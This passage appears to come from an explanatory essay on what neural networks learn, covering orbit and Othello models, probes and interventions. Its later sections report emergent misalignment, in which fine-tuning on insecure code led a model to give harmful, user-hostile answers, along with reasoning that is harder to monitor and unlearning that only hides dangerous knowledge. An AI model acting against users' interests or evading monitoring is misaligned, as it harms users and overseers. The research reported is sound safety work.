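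The researchers then tested the network's inductive bias on small new tasks. They trained each of 100 copies on 100 examples of a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, the quantities Newton's theory uses. A network that organised orbits by these quantities should give similar outputs for similar states. But the copies often gave different outputs for very similar states and similar outputs for very different ones.

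Force was a more direct test. The researchers trained the network to output the force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it the correct value at 1% of the points. Its predictions elsewhere were poor. They then trained it to output the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, and used a program to search for a short formula that matched its outputs. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas. One was

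F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)),

which does not mention distance at all. The formula need not be what the network computed, since a search program will return something even when the outputs follow no simple law. The lack of any consistent formula is the stronger evidence. As a control, the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicted force by averaging the two most similar known cases, and the search program recovered Newton's law from its outputs every time.

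One objection is that the control had information the network might not have been able to work out. A light planet's orbit barely depends on its mass, because a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is also harder to move. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two correct force values from every test orbit in the training data, so the network only had to work out the distance at the other points. In the solar-system test, they also scaled each planet's forces to a maximum of 1, which removes the effect of mass. The predictions were still poor. Training a new network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses did not help either.

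It may also be unreasonable to expect a network that only had to predict positions to learn Newton's law. The researchers found a similar pattern with Othello, a board game in which players place and flip discs. Networks trained on records of games nearly always proposed legal moves. When the researchers then trained one of these networks to reconstruct the board, it made mistakes, but the incorrect board often allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The network had learned the distinctions it needed for its original task, but not all the distinctions that matter in the game.

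A small test with OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave mostly poor results. Each model received 450 positions, with the force given at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data, but the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so the test partly measured whether the models could recognise that the law applied.

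### Whether a different design finds the force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol. The symbols didn't indicate that interval 3,000 was next to interval 3,001, so the network had to learn the layout of space from examples. Liu and colleagues examined the released network and found that it had learned this layout only roughly. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds, which would make it hard to calculate distances, let alone forces.

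They built new networks that received coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then looked for the force and the dimensions of the ellipse in the networks' internal activity using *linear probes*, which are simple formulas fitted to predict a quantity from that activity. The table gives the share of the variation in each quantity that the best probe recovered.

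| Past positions the network could use | Force | Dimensions of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | About 90% |
| 100 | About 90% | 99.8% |

The same architecture, trained on the same kind of orbits, therefore seems to lean towards Newton's description or Kepler's depending on how much of the past it can see. An approximate form of Newton's law shows why two positions favour force. If the sun is at the origin, with its gravitational strength set to 1 as in these simulations, then

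next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position − t² × (current position)/r³,

where t is the time between observations. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last pulls it towards the sun. With the study's time step of 0.2, the pull moves the planet by about 0.04 at a distance of 1, and by 0.01 at a distance of 2. A network with only two positions needs to compute something very close to this correction to predict well. The restriction did much of the work of finding the law, as Liu and colleagues' own emphasis on inductive bias suggests.

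The networks that saw more positions made better predictions, probably because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Newton's law would be the better rule if a second sun were added, since the orbits would no longer be ellipses. Liu and colleagues suggest that a network that had learned the force would work better in unfamiliar situations like this, but they call this speculation. Their simulations contained one planet and a sun of fixed strength, so the results do not show that the networks had learned how force depends on mass.

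### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Training can also determine which of two rules a model follows. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. These examples fit both a narrow rule, "put security flaws in code", and a broad one, "act against the user's interests". Questions unrelated to code are discriminating inputs, because only the broad rule applies to them.

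The broad rule described the result better, though the model followed it only some of the time. On eight unrelated questions that the researchers had selected, the model gave harmful or hostile answers in about 20% of cases, while the original model gave none. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. In a control, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a class on computer security, and the broad misbehaviour did not appear. The misbehaviour must therefore have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions, not on the flawed code alone.

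Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues later investigated why models learn the broad rule. They trained models on bad medical advice, and to get one that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. The broad solution, which training produced without the penalty, fitted the examples better than the narrow one for a given amount of change to the weights, and small random changes to the weights harmed it less.

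Weight decay similarly favours circles over stored sums. A rule that covers more situations can need a smaller change than a narrower one, depending on what the model already contains. A model trained on a great deal of text about harmful characters may need only a small adjustment to act like one, and a larger adjustment to be harmful only about medicine, because that adds a condition. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides some support for this. It compares individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, before and after fine-tuning in several models, including ones with emergent misalignment, and finds that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in earlier training.

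Good behaviour spreads less reliably. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape the character of Anthropic's Claude models often change their behaviour only in narrow contexts. In the earlier experiment, for example, training on blackmail-like scenarios barely improved results on a wider audit. But Anthropic has found that training on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably can improve a model's behaviour more widely, so training for good behaviour does not always produce a narrow rule.

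The amount each rule requires a model to change might explain both patterns. If a model already behaves well in most situations, declining in one familiar kind of test may need only a small local change. Training it to deceive users across thousands of examples conflicts with much more of its existing behaviour. This is a guess, and testing it would require a way to measure the necessary change before training. Until researchers have one, they have to test a model widely after fine-tuning, even if the training examples all concern one subject.

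Lindsey gives another reason to look inside models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model writes out less of its work, asking for its rule or reading its reasoning will reveal less about how it reached an answer. Anthropic's interpretability team has accordingly moved from trying to understand networks completely towards monitoring models and investigating particular failures.

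### Information a network has and information it uses

A probe that recovers a quantity from a network's activity shows that the information is there, but the network may not use it. In the orbit simulations, the sun's strength never changed, so distance alone determined the force. Any network that represents distance therefore contains the information needed to calculate force. A linear probe recovered about 90% of the variation in force even from the network with 100 positions, which Liu and colleagues regard as Keplerian. Vafa and colleagues point out that when a probe can recover several descriptions of the world, it cannot show which one the network relies on. The same limit applies to the groupings of similar tasks found inside models in ConceptARC-100.

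An *intervention* is a change to part of a model's internal activity, made to measure the effect on the output. If the network that added modulo 113 used the circle method, the activity of its 512 neurons should have mattered only through ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except these patterns, the network's error measure fell by half, so the rest of the activity had been slightly harmful. When they removed only the ten patterns, the error measure rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that a network would score by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

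The two results support each other. Removing the ten patterns could have damaged the network simply because any large change would, but a much broader removal that left them in place did no damage. Replacing the activity of 433 neurons with values calculated from simple trigonometric formulas also did not change accuracy at all, which is good evidence that the formulas captured what those neurons contributed.

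When removing part of a network has little effect, the result is harder to interpret, because another part may do the same job. The pizza network had several circles working in parallel, so someone who removed one and found that most answers stayed the same might wrongly conclude that the network did not use circles.

Changing a quantity is often more informative than removing it. If Liu and colleagues' two-position network uses force to predict orbits, doubling the force in its internal activity should double the planet's deflection, from about 0.04 to 0.08 at a distance of 1. If the prediction stays the same, the probe found information that the network does not use, or at least not there. The doubled force would work like a discriminating input, because the two possibilities predict different deflections. Liu and colleagues relied on probes alone, so their evidence that the network computes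 with force is correlational.

Interventions also work on language models, though they usually support narrower conclusions. Shone and Dunlap found that adding the output of selected neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need training. This shows that those neurons can produce the behaviour, but a different part of the model might produce it when nobody intervenes. To find out, a researcher would also have to switch the neurons off when the behaviour occurs naturally.

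Shone and Dunlap's work on *unlearning*, training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, shows why it can matter in practice what training leaves inside a model. A model that has lost some facts about hacking may give the same wrong answers on a test as one that still has them but doesn't use them. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they examined appeared to hide the knowledge behind something like a switch instead of removing it. A developer who relied on the test score alone would not know that someone might be able to turn the knowledge back on.
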